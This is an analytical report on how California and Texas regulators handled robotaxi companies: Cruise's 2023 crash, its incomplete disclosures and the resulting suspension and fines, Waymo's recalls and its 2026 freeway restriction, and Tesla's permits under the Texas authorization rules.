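The DMV then wrote that the omission "hinders the ability of the department to effectively and timely evaluate" the safety of Cruise's vehicles, and so puts the public at risk. The DMV learned of the dragging only from another government agency, and in the meantime Cruise's cars kept driving in the city with the same fault. On this reasoning, candor is a safety requirement, because an agency that cannot watch the cars itself will leave a dangerous one on the road if the operator withholds information.

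The order also links the two grounds closely. Either was legally sufficient, but the DMV based both on the same 20 feet of driving, and it repeated its finding about the cars' performance in the paragraph on misrepresentation. The omission was serious because the maneuver was dangerous, so the order doesn't show what the DMV would have done about a company that hid something harmless.

The car in the crash was operating under Cruise's deployment permit, but the DMV also suspended the driverless testing permit, reasoning that a car under that permit might behave the same way. It again cited the omission as well as the driving. It left Cruise's permit to test with a safety driver in place.

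Cruise had five days to request a hearing, but the suspension would have stayed in force while it waited for one. The DMV set no end date. To apply for reinstatement, Cruise had to provide:

- an analysis of the root cause of the crash
- any changes it had made, with a demonstration of how it had tested and validated them
- changes to its safety procedures and hazard analysis for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users
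- updated training on those procedures
- a detailed explanation of why it "did not initially share complete and unedited incident data" with the DMV
- any changes in procedure so that it would provide such data
- a full analysis of whether the car's movement after its complete stop was an unreasonable risk to safety
- everything it had given NHTSA for the federal investigation

Five of these eight demands concern the car and how Cruise managed its risks. Two concern the company's disclosures, so a software fix alone would not have restored the permits. The demand for NHTSA's materials concerns both, because it would have let the DMV compare what Cruise told different regulators.

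### The CPUC's fine

The DMV's suspension automatically stopped Cruise's driverless passenger service. On December 1, 2023, the CPUC opened its own case, which was only about disclosure. It based the case on the incomplete phone call of October 3, the 15-day wait for a full account and the October 24 blog post. Even Cruise's written answer of October 19 described the pullover maneuver without mentioning that the car had dragged anyone. The CPUC could learn of the dragging only by watching the video that came with the answer.

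The CPUC did not have to prove that Cruise meant to mislead anyone, and Cruise conceded at a hearing in February 2024 that intent was irrelevant to whether it had broken Rule 1.1.

The size of the fine was still undecided. The CPUC's order had listed several penalty laws with very different maximums. A general law on public utilities allows up to $100,000 per offense and counts each day as a separate offense. Fifteen days would come to up to $1.5 million, about the figure that Fortune (2023) reported as the possible penalty. A narrower law on passenger carriers allows up to $7,500.

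In January 2024 Cruise offered $75,000 and additional reports on collisions and cars that stopped in traffic lanes, and it asked for mediation. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), Judge Robert Mason refused mediation because Cruise was the only party and would be negotiating "against and with itself". He told Cruise to explain why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise raised its offer, and in June 2024 the CPUC imposed the $112,500 penalty. Kachwala and Shepardson reported that the agency called it the maximum penalty allowable. It was the maximum under the carrier law, but the CPUC had originally raised the possibility of a much larger one.

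The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) had opposed the settlement as Cruise first proposed it. The agency considered the reports Cruise had commissioned from Quinn Emanuel and Exponent inaccurate and incomplete, and thought the CPUC needed to build its own record. The agency also wanted standards for giving the CPUC complete video and audio, which it considered the best evidence for checking a company's account of a crash. That request was sensible after a dispute over which video Cruise had played. The agency thought a full evidentiary hearing, where Cruise's representatives would have testified under oath, would cost little and cause little delay. The CPUC postponed the hearing and then settled.

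The law that capped the fine at $7,500 a day describes it as "an alternative to canceling, revoking, or suspending the permit". So in the one California case that concerned disclosure alone, the CPUC fined Cruise and left its permit formally in place. But the DMV had already taken Cruise's driverless cars off the road, so the CPUC had no urgent reason to do the same, which weakens the case as evidence.

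### The federal penalties

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million over the two crash reports that left out the dragging. NHTSA asserted in the consent order that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four more, adding details about what the driving system had done. All four were low-speed crashes with no deaths or severe injuries. The amendments show that the October report was not the only one with gaps, but they don't suggest that Cruise routinely hid serious harm.

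The order runs for two years, and NHTSA could extend it for a third. It obliges Cruise to report every 90 days on four subjects:

- how many cars it ran and how far they drove, by zip code
- significant software updates
- known traffic violations, whether or not the police issued a citation
- the measures it uses to judge safety, including results that would make it shrink its operations

Cruise also had to submit a plan for complying with the crash-reporting rules and meet with NHTSA every quarter, with GM's representatives present. Much of what Cruise had to provide under the settlement was performance data that the Standing General Order does not require. NHTSA used a settlement over a reporting violation to learn more about how Cruise's cars drove.

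In November 2024, federal prosecutors resolved a criminal case against Cruise through a deferred prosecution agreement. They charged the company with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, but agreed not to pursue the charge while Cruise met certain terms. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise admitted the charge and accepted responsibility for it. The company agreed to pay $500,000, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year. Prosecutors could take the charge to court if Cruise broke the terms within three years.

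An official from the Transportation Department's inspector general's office, which investigated the case with the FBI, said the agreement held Cruise accountable for its "lack of candor". Prosecutors gave the company credit for being candid later. Cruise had told them early about its internal investigation, published the findings, pointed out facts likely to interest them, shared some privileged documents and made witnesses available. The prosecutors also noted that the employees Cruise had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

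### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

The federal agreement seems to contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding. In January 2024 the firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that Cruise employees intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for an offense that requires intent.

Quinn Emanuel found it implausible that Cruise would send the recording to NHTSA on October 3 while trying to hide it from the DMV, especially when the agencies could share information. The firm also pointed out that the reported relief after the DMV briefing does not prove an earlier intent to deceive.

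This is a good argument against a coordinated plan to bury the video. It is less convincing against the narrower suspicion that some employees realized the regulators had missed the dragging and decided not to point it out. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency objected to Quinn Emanuel's use of the city meeting as evidence of good faith. The objection is reasonable, since the city officials found out about the dragging by asking.

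Prosecutors gave much the same account of the briefing, accepting that Cruise's employees had tried to show NHTSA the video and that technical difficulties had kept the dragging from playing. Their charge concerned the one-day report. It covers more than concealment, because intent to "influence" an investigation is enough. A report written to keep NHTSA's attention on the Nissan's driver might qualify even if Cruise had already sent the video. That is only one possible reading, and prosecutors did not say in their announcement whose intent they meant or how they would have proved it.

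Neither account was tested at trial. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and described its finding as provisional. Cruise made its admission in a negotiation that spared it prosecution, so it had reason to accept wording it might have contested in court. On the one-day report, the admission still deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's finding, because only the admission went against Cruise's interest. The admission doesn't show that Cruise deliberately misled the DMV, which the charge did not allege. Together, the two accounts show at most that Cruise intended, as it admitted, to influence NHTSA through a false report. They don't prove a wider plan to hide the dragging.

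### Whether candor decided the suspension

In a passage that Koopman quotes, Quinn Emanuel called the suspension of Cruise's permits "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound", meaning Cruise's handling of its regulators. But the firm had excluded the safety of the cars from its review, so it could not judge how much concerns about their performance had contributed.

Evidence supports this view. At the October 16 meeting, the officials were angry about what Cruise had failed to tell them. The message that reached Raman from the Governor's Office a week later was also about the video. Gordon gave the same reason when Vogt asked him to hold off.

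The expansion request supports the same conclusion. Cruise had been discussing a larger San Francisco fleet with the DMV in the weeks before the suspension. On the evening of October 16, Alvarado reported that a DMV official wanted to "close out this incident before moving on to our ramp up plan". The DMV had received the Full Video three days earlier. If the official's words reflected the agency's thinking, it still considered expansion possible after seeing the dragging. But the official may have just been polite, and the account comes from a Cruise employee who was trying to repair the relationship.

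The delay before the suspension is weaker evidence than it first appears that the DMV acted because of Cruise's lack of candor rather than the danger of its cars. The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the Full Video, which is slow for an agency that believed the cars were an immediate danger. But by October 13 it knew about both the dragging and Cruise's failure to mention it, so the delay after that date is equally hard to explain under either motive. DMV officials were also still asking on October 16 why the car had moved, and an agency needs some time to investigate and write an order that may face a legal challenge.

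The main evidence against the candor explanation is that the cars had a dangerous fault. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in early November because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was, which could increase the risk of injury. The recall came after the DMV's order, so the DMV could not have relied on it, but it confirmed the DMV's inference that the problem went beyond one car. NHTSA was also investigating other incidents besides the dragging, including two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

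Cruise said in the recall report that new software would have kept the car still on October 2. If that update had fixed the whole problem, a suspension lasting many months would suggest that the DMV was waiting for something else. But Koopman argues that the crash exposed wider weaknesses, such as the software's failure to foresee a collision in the next lane, and he calls for fundamental changes in Cruise's technology and operations. If he is right, the DMV had good reason to keep the driverless cars off the road even after the update.

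The DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver. Koopman notes that a safety driver, or a rule that the car must wait for remote confirmation before moving after hitting a pedestrian, could have prevented the dragging entirely. But a safety driver doesn't make a company's briefings more honest, so the DMV's restriction was better suited to the danger on the road than to the misrepresentation.

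Cruise's chief legal officer understood the order similarly. On the day of the suspension, he told a colleague that the DMV's main concern was that the car had not recognized a person underneath it, and that the briefing was its second concern.

The DMV had also acted on Cruise's performance two months earlier, when nobody was accusing the company of withholding anything about a crash. On August 18, 2023, eight days after the CPUC let Cruise expand, the DMV asked it to halve its San Francisco fleet. Mission Local (2023) reported several incidents from the week in between. Nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped in the middle of a street in North Beach and blocked traffic in all directions. Another froze and then drove into a construction zone on the wrong side of the road. On the night of August 17, a fire engine on its way to an emergency hit a Cruise car in an intersection and injured the car's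 passenger. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night while the DMV investigated.

Hull (2023) reported the fleet cut as an order, but the DMV described it in its own statement as a request that Cruise accepted. The rules at the time gave the DMV no formal power to cut a fleet, so short of suspending the permit, it had to ask. An agency will only ask if it expects the company to keep its word and report honestly on the results.

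The August cut therefore supports both sides. It shows that the DMV was willing to act on bad driving alone, and that it had grounds for concern about Cruise's cars well before the crash. The DMV negotiated that reduction, but after the crash and an incomplete briefing it suspended Cruise without notice. The difference can't be credited to candor alone, because the driving was also worse, since dragging an injured woman along a street is a graver failure than blocking traffic.

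Cruise's candor probably influenced how the DMV responded more than whether it responded. The agency would very likely have acted even if Cruise had described the dragging fully on October 3, but it might have accepted another fleet cut, or a voluntary pause until the software was fixed, since that approach had worked in August. By late October the DMV had little reason to accept an arrangement that depended on Cruise's word.

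This remains a judgment, because the evidence about the DMV's motives is poor. The agency's published reasons list both grounds without ranking them, and nearly everything else comes from people at Cruise. The report of the DMV's anger on October 23 passed through an official in the Governor's Office and a consultant before it reached Raman. Nobody outside the DMV can say whether it would have suspended a company that was candid about the same crash, or a dishonest one whose car had stopped and stayed still.

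### What the suspension cost

Two days after the DMV's order, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, including in states that had not suspended it. In an email to NHTSA, it said it wanted to reflect on how to "earn public trust". In the recall report, it said the pause gave it time to address the underlying risk.

Cruise's chief executive and another co-founder then resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut a quarter of its workforce, according to Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024). Cruise returned to the road in April 2024 with a small fleet of human-driven cars in Phoenix. In May it resumed autonomous driving under human supervision, as its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) confirms. By November it was doing so in Phoenix and Dallas but had not regained permission to carry passengers in driverless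 cars in California.

Cruise never resumed driverless service after the suspension. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The suspension alone cannot explain that decision, since robotaxis were expensive before the crash and GM might have ended the funding anyway. But by then Cruise had gone more than a year without driverless service while Waymo, its main rival in San Francisco, continued to operate.

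The three fines, all for what Cruise had reported or failed to report, came to $2,112,500. GM's settlement with the injured woman, worth at least $8 million, was nearly four times as large. In June 2023 GM's chief executive had repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion in revenue by 2030, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The forecast was a hope rather than a valuation of Cruise, but it gives an idea of what GM thought was at stake. The fines were too small to matter much to a company with those expectations. Losing permission to operate was far more expensive, but the DMV had based that decision on Cruise's driving as well as its reporting.

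## Waymo: permits widened from 2023, then restricted on freeways in 2026

Waymo kept its California permits when the DMV suspended Cruise's, and over the next three years the state let it serve a much larger area. Then, on November 11, 2026, the DMV barred its driverless cars from every freeway in California. The agency's public explanation was entirely about driving, so Waymo's case can show how the DMV treats a company it accuses of bad driving but not of dishonesty. Waymo has still been reluctant to disclose some things, though it disclosed others promptly.

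### Crash figures, trade secrets and remote workers

Waymo publishes its crash counts and compares them with those of human drivers. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company currently claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury. Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it files with NHTSA, so outsiders can check them, but it supplies the mileage itself. For human drivers, it uses police records adjusted for unreported crashes. Its researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025.

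These figures come from Waymo, which has the most to gain from them, and estimating how often humans crash takes some judgment. Still, a gap this large would probably remain after substantial adjustments. More fundamentally, the figures count only crashes. A robotaxi that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone slightly improves Waymo's crash rate, because it adds miles without a collision.

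Waymo has been less open about how it runs its service. In January 2022 it sued the DMV to stop the agency from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application and related correspondence under California's public records law. The DMV had let Waymo black out what the company considered trade secrets, and the requester objected. The disputed passages included descriptions of how Waymo's cars handle emergencies and how the company analyzes crashes. A Sacramento judge blocked the release the next month.

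The lawsuit doesn't show a lack of candor as defined here, because the DMV already had the full text. But the lawsuit did make it harder for anyone else to judge whether the DMV had examined Waymo properly. Some secrecy is reasonable in a competitive industry, but the case for it is weaker with crash analysis, since other companies could use the lessons to make their cars safer.

Waymo was also slow to describe its remote workers, who advise its cars in unclear situations. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of them were in the Philippines but could not say how many. Waymo gave numbers only after Senator Ed Markey pressed for them, telling him that about 70 workers were on duty at any time, around half of them in the Philippines. Peña may not have known the number at the hearing, and the Senate doesn't license robotaxis.

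The cars' dependence on these workers had become obvious two months earlier. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended service and explained within days that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. The explanation was prompt and specific, but San Francisco had been asking about stranded robotaxis since before the CPUC's vote in August 2023.

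### What Waymo told federal regulators about its faults

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA and fix them. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it can carry out a recall by changing their software or limiting where they drive. It calls its recalls voluntary, meaning NHTSA did not order them. Its recall reports usually give dates for both the fault and the response, so they are good evidence of how quickly it acted.

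| Fault | Waymo's first response | Recall | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | New software on November 7, 2024 | Filed May 12, 2025 | 1,212 |
| Passing stopped school buses | New software from November 5, 2025; first known event on September 22 | Decided December 2, 2025 | 3,067 |
| Driving into floodwater | Limits on driving on April 20, 2026, the day of the event | Decided April 24, 2026 | 3,791 |
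| Entering freeway construction zones | Limits on freeway driving after events in April 2026, and again on May 19 | Decided June 8, 2026 | 3,871 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | New software on November 6, 2026; events from October 1 | Filed November 19, 2026 | 4,488 |

Waymo usually changed its cars before it recalled them. The longest delay involved the gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software that the company had replaced six months earlier. The faulty software was not on the road during the delay, and NHTSA already knew of the problem because it had been investigating since 2024. The 2026 recalls came much sooner after Waymo's first response.

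In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told NHTSA that its own software update had made its cars dangerous around school buses. Waymo had programmed the cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The update, which was dated August 20, 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, the software sometimes treated it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

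Waymo was less forthcoming about how often the fault had caused its cars to pass stopped school buses. It reported 12 citations linked to the fault between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions. But citations miss some events, including the first that Waymo identified, on September 22. Its engineers had found the fault while studying an increase in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses, so the company must have had a broader count, which the report does not include.

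The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count using cameras on its buses. By late November it had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stay away from its schools while children were getting on and off buses, and the company declined. Both counts may be right, since the district included passes from before the September release and some that Waymo may have attributed to other causes. But Waymo's repair did not end the problem, as the district reported more passes after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened a case in January 2026.

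NHTSA had opened its own investigation in October, more than a month before Waymo decided on the recall. The recall was legally voluntary, but it doesn't show that Waymo would have filed one if no regulator had been asking questions.

**The child in Santa Monica.** Waymo responded faster to its most sensitive crash. On January 23, 2026, one of its cars hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted NHTSA the same day, although the rules allowed five days. It also said its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact.

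NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at that hour. Waymo argued, based on its model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison addresses how quickly a driver reacts once the child appears, not whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past double-parked cars outside a school. Waymo could have been candid about the crash and still be wrong about how well its car drove.

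On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding that same day, and decided on a recall four days later. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". Its account of the event doesn't include what happened to the car in the water. A recall report has to describe a defect, so Waymo may have had no duty to include more. But after Cruise's crash reports, a regulator has good reason to ask what happened next.

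Waymo acted quickly on most of these faults and explained their causes clearly, but was less thorough in reporting how often they occurred. The record contains nothing comparable to Cruise's silence about the dragging.

### How the permits grew

When the DMV suspended Cruise in October 2023, Waymo could already charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. In March 2024 the CPUC let Waymo extend the paid service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, over objections from local governments. As in August 2023, the CPUC's staff left oversight of the cars' driving to the DMV.

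The DMV approved a much larger expansion on November 21, 2025. Until then, Waymo's permit had covered the Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The new area covered the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. Waymo was then providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County.

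Waymo still needed the CPUC's permission to run its passenger service in the new areas. The CPUC granted it in August 2026 for Sacramento, San Diego, and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). This was the last approval Waymo needed in San Diego, according to *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026).

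Neither agency waited for Waymo to have a clean record. The DMV expanded Waymo's permit four days after the company finished installing its school-bus fix, while NHTSA was still investigating. The CPUC gave its approval about two months after Waymo recalled its cars for driving into freeway construction zones.

The approvals show that a company could admit serious faults to federal regulators without losing its chance to grow in California. They are weak evidence that the agencies were rewarding Waymo for admitting and repairing its faults, though the timing is consistent with that. The CPUC doesn't judge driving performance when it approves an expansion, and Waymo's trouble with school buses drew attention in Austin and Atlanta, not California.

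### Thirteen cars in construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. A robotaxi's mistakes are more dangerous on freeways, because cars move fast and road crews may be working a few feet away.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a construction zone on April 11, 2026. Five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that can limit where the cars drive, restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures.

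On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. The second possibility is more worrying, because a car can recognize a work zone and still drive into it if it ranks the dangers wrongly. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple riding in a San Francisco robotaxi that sped through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit.

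The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The pause covered Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). On June 1 Waymo's Safety Board, which decides on recalls, asked for more information. On June 8 it decided to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel.

Waymo began installing new software on June 16. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones, prioritize them over other freeway hazards and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed how it kept cars away from planned closures and gave its remote workers more ability to help a car that entered one. The company reported that it began resuming freeway driving on June 25, whereas MyNewsLA puts the return in late July. Both dates may be right if Waymo restored the service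 in stages.

The June report is fairly good disclosure. Waymo dated the 13 entries, explained what had gone wrong and updated the report on July 2, after the repair. It also wrote that its committee had considered "other events", but did not say how many there were or describe them.

### The failures return

The repair did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Wilkins reports, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed with cones. The 11 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

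The DMV based its decision on two Bay Area incidents. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where California Highway Patrol cars were holding back all the vehicles behind them. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. A video of the encounter spread widely.

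The US 101 incident probably happened on November 9 and the traffic break a day later, although Potter dates them to November 5 and 6. Waymo's recall filing dates an entry into a closure by three cars to November 9, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places both of the DMV's incidents in the previous week. The later dates assume that three cars did not enter a closure twice within a few days.

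The difference matters for judging both the company and the agency. On the earlier dates, the cars entered the closure before Waymo's latest software update, and the DMV took almost a week to respond. On the later dates, the update had already failed, and the DMV acted within two days.

### The DMV's restriction

On November 11 the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for deployment and one for testing. Waymo may not carry passengers or test driverless cars on any California freeway, but it can continue on other streets. The restriction became public only on November 17, after the *San Francisco Business Times* reported it, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), while the DMV had announced Cruise's suspension on the day it took effect. The six-day delay is not evidence that Waymo lacked candor with the DMV, which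 already knew about the restriction, but it kept the public from learning about a danger that the DMV considered urgent.

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones with workers and equipment in them. "Imminent hazard" is the standard in the DMV's 2026 regulations for restricting a permit immediately. Groveman added that the incidents happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions after the May 18 entries. He did not specify whether he meant restrictions imposed by the DMV or the ones Waymo had adopted itself.

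In its statements, the DMV doesn't accuse Waymo of hiding an incident, misdescribing one or reporting one late. It publicly cited misrepresentation when it suspended Cruise, and it would have had little reason to keep quiet about a similar finding against Waymo. The restriction therefore very probably rests on performance alone, although statements to the press don't always list every ground for an order.

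The conditions for lifting the restriction support this reading. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in the conditions they are designed for. The DMV will review Waymo's corrective measures and keep the restriction in place if it still finds an imminent hazard. MyNewsLA mentions no condition on how Waymo reports incidents, whereas Cruise had to explain why it had not shared complete data.

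The restriction also shows the limits of Waymo's safety statistics. The 11 closed-lane incidents caused no crashes, so they could not have worsened the company's crash rate. Even if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers overall, they can have a specific fault that endangers road workers. The DMV acted on that fault without waiting for someone to be hurt, and it did not need to dispute the 95 percent figure to do so.

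The DMV also limited its response to the places where the fault appeared. The failures happened on freeways, nobody was injured, and the DMV could now restrict part of a service, a power it had lacked when it dealt with Cruise. These are simpler explanations for the limited response than Waymo's better relations with the agency.

### Waymo's response

Waymo complied and paused its driverless freeway service nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where it had been using freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's DMV has no authority outside California, so Waymo paused more service than the agency could require. But Cruise had also stopped its cars nationwide after its suspension, and a company facing the same fault in every city has practical reasons to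 pause.

Waymo played the problem down in public. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters", and Potter quotes it calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so the incidents were rare. But the DMV's word, "recurring", is more accurate, because Waymo's own filings list 13 entries in April and May and 11 more in October and November.

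Waymo filed two recalls on November 19 and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. One concerns the closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed the second fault with new software.

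The public learned of the October incidents from the closed-lane filing, but only after the DMV had acted. Whether Waymo had told the DMV about them earlier is unclear. Federal crash reporting doesn't cover a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing. The DMV named incidents in May and November, and its phrase "recurring incursions" may refer only to those, or may mean that it knew about October too.

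In June, Waymo told NHTSA that it had a remedy for cars driving into construction zones. If similar failures began again on October 1, a candid operator would have told its regulators promptly, even if no form required it. Whether Waymo did so is the most important open question about its candor. There is no evidence that it failed to, but the DMV's silence on the subject doesn't prove that Waymo reported the failures.

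Even if Waymo reported everything, regulators now have less reason to rely on its assurances about freeways. It made changes after the April entries, again in June and again on November 6, and after each change its cars drove into another closure. Waymo may well have believed that each change would work, but trustworthiness also depends on whether a company's statements turn out to be right. A regulator can accept an honest company's account of what went wrong and still demand proof that the problem is fixed, as the DMV has done.

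Waymo did not have that proof by the end of November. Rivers reported on November 30 that the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. In the meantime, it was keeping its driverless cars off freeways but still testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV had given no timeline for its review, so the restriction was still in place as December 2026 began.

Because Waymo's recall is still open, the DMV's rule on open recalls would also let it suspend the cars that Waymo uses on ordinary streets. Suspending them would make little sense while they stay off freeways, where the fault appears. But the rule can discourage candor, because a company that reports a defect before it has a complete fix gives the DMV a legal reason to stop its cars.

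## Tesla: withheld crash narratives and a service without a driverless permit

The DMV could restrict Waymo because Waymo held driverless permits. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Texas in 2025 but held no driverless permit in California because it had not applied for one. Tesla has also kept more of its crash record from the public than Waymo has, but that is not why it lacked a permit.

### A Bay Area service that needed drivers

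Tesla held the most basic of the DMV's permits, which allows a company to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver. In early 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla had not applied for a more advanced one, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles in California since 2019 and only 562 since 2016. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 30, 2025 (California DMV, 2026). MarkLines' *Tesla not taking steps toward driverless vehicle permits in California* contrasts Tesla's inaction in 2025 with chief executive Elon Musk's repeated promises that a driverless service in the state was months away. No later application has come to light.

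Without a DMV deployment permit, Tesla could not join the CPUC's driverless deployment program, so its Bay Area ride service needed a person behind the wheel. Tesla carried paying passengers there under an ordinary CPUC charter permit, which covers cars with human drivers. According to IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tesla acknowledged in its shareholder update for the last quarter of 2025 that its Bay Area cars still needed safety drivers, while in Austin it was expanding a service without them.

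Legally, then, the Bay Area service resembled a limousine company whose drivers used driver-assistance software. Consistent with this, Tesla reported no autonomous test miles for 2025, so it cannot have counted its passenger trips as autonomous testing.

This classification reduces what Tesla has to disclose. A company that tests autonomous vehicles in California has had to report how far they drove and when the safety driver took over, and the DMV publishes the results. Trips with driver assistance are left out of these reports, although NHTSA's crash-reporting order still covers them. A large company could easily complete the 50,000 test miles that California now requires with a safety driver, since 100 cars driving 100 miles a day would take five days. The reports might deter Tesla more, because they would show how often its drivers had to intervene. But Tesla may just have judged that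 its software was not ready.

### What Texas requires

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with safety monitors in the cars. Texas did not yet require state authorization for such a service. Texas cities cannot regulate autonomous vehicles, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, so Austin compiles a public list of incidents and works with the companies informally.

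The Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025, and since May 28, 2026 a company has needed authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to run driverless vehicles commercially. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* sets out the process. The company gives its contact details and acknowledges a statement that its vehicles meet six conditions:

- they can obey traffic law
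- they carry a recording device
- their driving system complies with federal law
- they can reach a minimal risk condition if that system fails
- they have a Texas registration and title
- they have insurance

It also certifies that it has given the state police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. The authorization is free and never expires.

| | California's 2026 rules | Texas since May 28, 2026 |
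|---|---|---|
| Evidence before driverless service | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, 50,000 without one, and a safety case | The company's own statement that its vehicles meet the six conditions |
| Dangerous driving | Immediate action for an imminent hazard | Action if serious injury has resulted or is likely, after the company has had time to fix the problem |
| Misleading the agency about safety | Ground for immediate suspension | Not among the grounds TxDMV describes |
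| Routine reports to the state | Crashes, miles driven, immobilized cars and police notices | A list of active vehicles, and material changes to the application within 30 days |

TxDMV can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorization, but it must first notify the company and give it time to correct the problem. It issues a decision only if the company fails to certify that it has done so. The company can then request a review and a hearing, and if the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of TxDMV's request for one, the authorization is automatically reinstated. Texas therefore relies on the company's word both when the company applies and when it says it has fixed a problem. Waymo's repeated freeway repairs show that a company can sincerely believe it has fixed a problem and be wrong. Other Texas laws may punish a false certification, but TxDMV doesn't list dishonesty as a reason to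 withdraw an authorization.

TxDMV has at least given the public a way to report serious safety concerns, through an online complaint process announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The agency warns that it is unlikely to act on anything that doesn't threaten serious injury or death, which would exclude most of the blocked streets that San Francisco complained about in 2023.

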